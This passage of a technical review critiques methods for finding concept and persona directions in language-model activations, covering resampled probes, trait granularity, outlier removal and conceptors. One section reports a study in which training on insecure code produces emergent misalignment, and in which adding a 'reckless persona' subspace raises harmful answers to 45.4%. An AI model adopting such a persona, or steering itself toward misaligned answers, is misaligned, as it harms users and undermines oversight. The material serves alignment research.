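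These numbers don't show that translation changes the sentiment direction. If two datasets have the same underlying direction and each has a split-half agreement of 0.25, the expected cosine between their full directions is only 0.40. The value of 0.76 is equally hard to interpret, because the translated messages came from the native ones and share their accidental features. Researchers need enough examples to measure the agreement within each source before they compare sources.

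### Resampling cannot find a constant confound

Sampling repeatedly from one dataset can give slightly different concept directions. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the whole collection of directions instead of choosing one, a method they call Gaussian Concept Subspace. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" or "town".

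1. Draw 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples at random, with replacement, and train a logistic-regression probe on them.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the weights of every probe.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the weights in each dimension, ignoring correlations between dimensions.
4. Draw new vectors from the normal distribution with that mean and those variances.

Most pairs of probe weight vectors had cosines between 0.8 and 0.9. Vectors drawn within one standard deviation of the mean had cosines above 0.93 and classified about as well as the original probes or better. We would expect this from averaging out sampling error, since the new vectors lie closer to the mean.

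However, all 1,000 samples come from the same 10,000 texts, so the spread of the distribution reflects only sampling error. A confound present throughout those texts affects every sample in the same way, so it shifts the mean without adding to the variance.

Resampling whole sources instead of individual examples would make the spread reflect uncertainty about the concept as well as sampling error, because confounds that differ between sources would add to the variance.

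The name is also misleading, because a distribution with some variance in each of several thousand dimensions is a cloud around one vector, not a space spanned by a few directions. To steer Llama-2-7B-chat to write joyful film reviews, Zhao and colleagues averaged the 1,000 sampled vectors and added that single vector to the activations. Steering with the average of vectors from within one standard deviation gave a joyfulness score of 2.98, compared with 3.02 for a probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference in means. It also produced less repetitive text than the probe.

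Averages from wider ranges, of two to five standard deviations, reached only 2.46–2.72. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that vectors near the centre represent the concept better. But if the sampling was symmetric, the average of 1,000 vectors lies almost exactly at the centre for any range. The five versions would be nearly the same vector, and their scores would differ mainly because of noise in the evaluation.

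### Directions that rotate from question to question

A generated dataset contains smaller sources, such as the prompts that elicit a trait and the questions the model answers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these sources agree. For each of 20 traits, including humour, sycophancy and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions. Each combination of prompt pair and question gave one difference vector, for a total of 500 per trait.

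They define a trait's granularity as the ratio of two average cosines:

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average cosine between difference vectors for the same question, and $A$ is the average cosine over all pairs of vectors. A value well above 1 means that different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the directions differ between questions, so the average of all 500 vectors mixes different directions.

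Values below 1 need a different reading. Suppose each vector has length one and is the sum of a shared part $c$, a part $a_q$ that depends on the question, a part $b_p$ that depends on the prompt pair, and an unrelated remainder, all at right angles. Vectors for the same question always come from different prompt pairs, while about one in five comparisons across questions involves the same prompt pair. So

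$$G \approx \frac{\|c\|^2 + \|a\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|b\|^2/5}$$

In Gemma 3 27B, half of the traits had a granularity below 1, and the lowest was 0.73, for hallucination. In this model, a value of 0.73 requires $\|b\|^2$ to be at least 1.9 times $\|c\|^2$. A low granularity can therefore mean that the prompt pairs give very different directions, rather than that the trait has one stable direction.

Traits with higher granularity tended to be somewhat harder to steer. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best steering layer and strength for each trait in three models, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by averaging the expression of the trait and the coherence of the text. The values they list give moderate rank correlations between granularity and the best score of −0.38 in Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 in Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 in Gemma 2 2B. Traits with higher granularity also tended to need more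 trials to reach a good setting.

#### When dropping outliers removes useful variety

A researcher may want to leave out prompt pairs whose directions differ from the rest. Robertson and colleagues tested this by keeping, at each layer, the largest group of prompt pairs whose average directions all had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7.

For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, the method excluded the same two of the five pairs at nearly every affected layer and raised the best score by 3.2 points, mostly by making the text more coherent. For the same trait in Gemma 3 27B, it excluded a different set of two pairs and lowered the score by an average of 1.3 points at matched settings. The researchers suggest that the larger model tolerated the outlying pairs and that excluding them removed useful diversity. Based on a short pilot test, the method was recommended for only 6 of the 60 combinations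 of model and trait.

For example, suppose three prompt pairs give $c + 2u$ and two give $c - 2u$, where the concept $c$ and the confound $u$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine between the two groups is −0.6, so the method drops the smaller group.

| Prompt pairs used | Average direction | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $c + 0.4u$ | 0.93 |
| The three that agree | $c + 2u$ | 0.45 |

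The outliers were valuable because their confound was reversed. If they had contained a long confound of their own, dropping them would have improved the average, as in the earlier example with one confound of length 10. Agreement between the prompt pairs looks the same in both cases, so the researchers needed steering tests to decide. Contrastive Covariance Steering avoids the risk of dropping useful outliers because it keeps every example and discounts directions instead.

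In Gemma 3 27B, scaling every difference vector to length one before averaging raised the scores for 12 of the 20 traits and lowered none by more than a point. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few vectors were about ten times as long as the rest and had dominated the ordinary average.

### One persona in four domains

Instead of averaging, one can extract a small subspace from each source and measure how much the subspaces overlap. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) did this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. He hypothesized that the model already represents a reckless speaker and that the training strengthens this representation.

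Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on examples from medicine, finance, sport and code. The model processed each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. For each domain, he stacked the activation differences and kept the four leading directions.

#### Principal angles

Two planes in ordinary space can share a line, and two four-dimensional subspaces can be close in some directions and far apart in others. Principal angles describe this. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains at right angles to the vectors already chosen. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are orthonormal and span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$. Nadaf's overlap is the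 average of their squares:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \cos^2\theta_i = \frac14\,\|U_1^\top U_2\|_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, 657 times as much, and ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs of domains.

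That ratio overstates the result, because activations don't vary equally in all 5,120 dimensions. If nearly all the variation were confined to 100 dimensions, random subspaces within them would overlap by 0.04 and the ratio would fall to 13, so the overlap would still be well above chance.

An average also doesn't show how the subspaces overlap. A value near 0.5 could mean that all four angles are about 45 degrees, or that the domains share two directions exactly and have nothing else in common.

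#### The shared core and its controls

Nadaf then combined the four subspaces into a shared core with eight dimensions, which captured 89–94% of each domain's subspace. Much of this high coverage could result from how the core was built. Suppose the core consists of the eight leading directions of the stacked subspaces. If the domains share two directions exactly and each has two more of its own, the core contains the two shared directions and six of the eight domain-specific ones. It then captures 87.5% of the subspaces on average, even though six of its eight directions each belong to only one domain. The overlap between pairs of domains is better evidence of sharing because it doesn't depend on a combined subspace.

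Comparing persona with other contrasts is more informative than comparing it with the random baseline. Nadaf repeated the extraction for writing style and topic. Style was even more consistent across domains than persona, with an overlap of 0.801, or a typical angle of about 25 degrees. To test whether the persona core was just part of the style core, he measured their overlap, which was 0.182, compared with 0.0016 for random eight-dimensional subspaces. The persona core's overlap with the topic core was 0.097. The persona core therefore has a stylistic component, but most of it is outside the style core.

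As with instructed lies, the shared directions may partly encode the wording of the system prompt, since every domain compares a reckless speaker with a careful one. The style control makes it unlikely that the directions reflect only the presence of some instruction, but they could still reflect instructions about recklessness in particular.

Interventions showed that the subspace affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations throughout training on bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training examples, so it may have stopped the model from playing a reckless character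 at all. These results all come from one model.

### Weighting directions instead of choosing how many to keep

Nadaf's choice of four directions per domain and eight for the core is somewhat arbitrary. The online essay *A conceptor by any other name* recommends a method that doesn't require choosing a number of directions. Its example uses 275 vectors, each the average activation for a role such as pirate or accountant. Subtracting their mean leaves vectors that span 274 dimensions. Keeping the whole span would include many directions that reflect small accidental differences between the roles. Keeping only the ten leading principal components would retain the tenth in full and discard the eleventh entirely.

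A conceptor gives every direction a weight between 0 and 1 instead. If $x_i$ are the $n$ role vectors, the conceptor $C$ is the matrix that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \|x_i - Cx_i\|^2 + \alpha^{-2}\|C\|_F^2$$

The first term rewards reproducing the vectors, and the second penalises large weights. With $R = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the solution is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

A principal direction along which the roles have variance $\lambda$ gets the weight $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. The constant $\alpha$, called the aperture, determines how much variance a direction needs. With $\alpha = 1$, four directions would have these weights:

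| Variance among roles | Whole span | Two leading components | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

To transfer a persona from one text to another, the essay proposes replacing the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + C(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

This is the formula for copying a trained subspace, with the conceptor replacing the hard projection $RR^\top$. In the original formula, $R$ was a matrix of directions, not of variances.

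The weights depend on variance, not relevance. If pirates and accountants also discuss different subjects, and the averaging has not removed that difference, the subject can receive a weight close to 1. Conceptors solve the problem of where to cut off the small directions, but they do not address large confounds.

Combining conceptors from several sources with a logical AND could help with that. When two conceptors have the same principal directions and aperture, AND adds the reciprocals of their variances along each direction. A direction with a variance of 100 in both sources then has an effective variance of 50 and a weight of 0.98. If its variance is 100 in one source and 0.1 in the other, its weight is only 0.09. AND keeps the directions that vary strongly in both sources, whereas the corresponding OR is close to pooling their data. AND is a gradual version of the earlier sum of projections,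 where a shared direction stood out from the confounds of individual sources.

The essay proposes a single conceptor for persona as a whole but reports no experiments. It mentions a 2024 study by Postmus and Abreu in which conceptors steered language models better than adding a vector did. One way to test the proposal would be to build the conceptor from some of the roles and use it to transfer the others.
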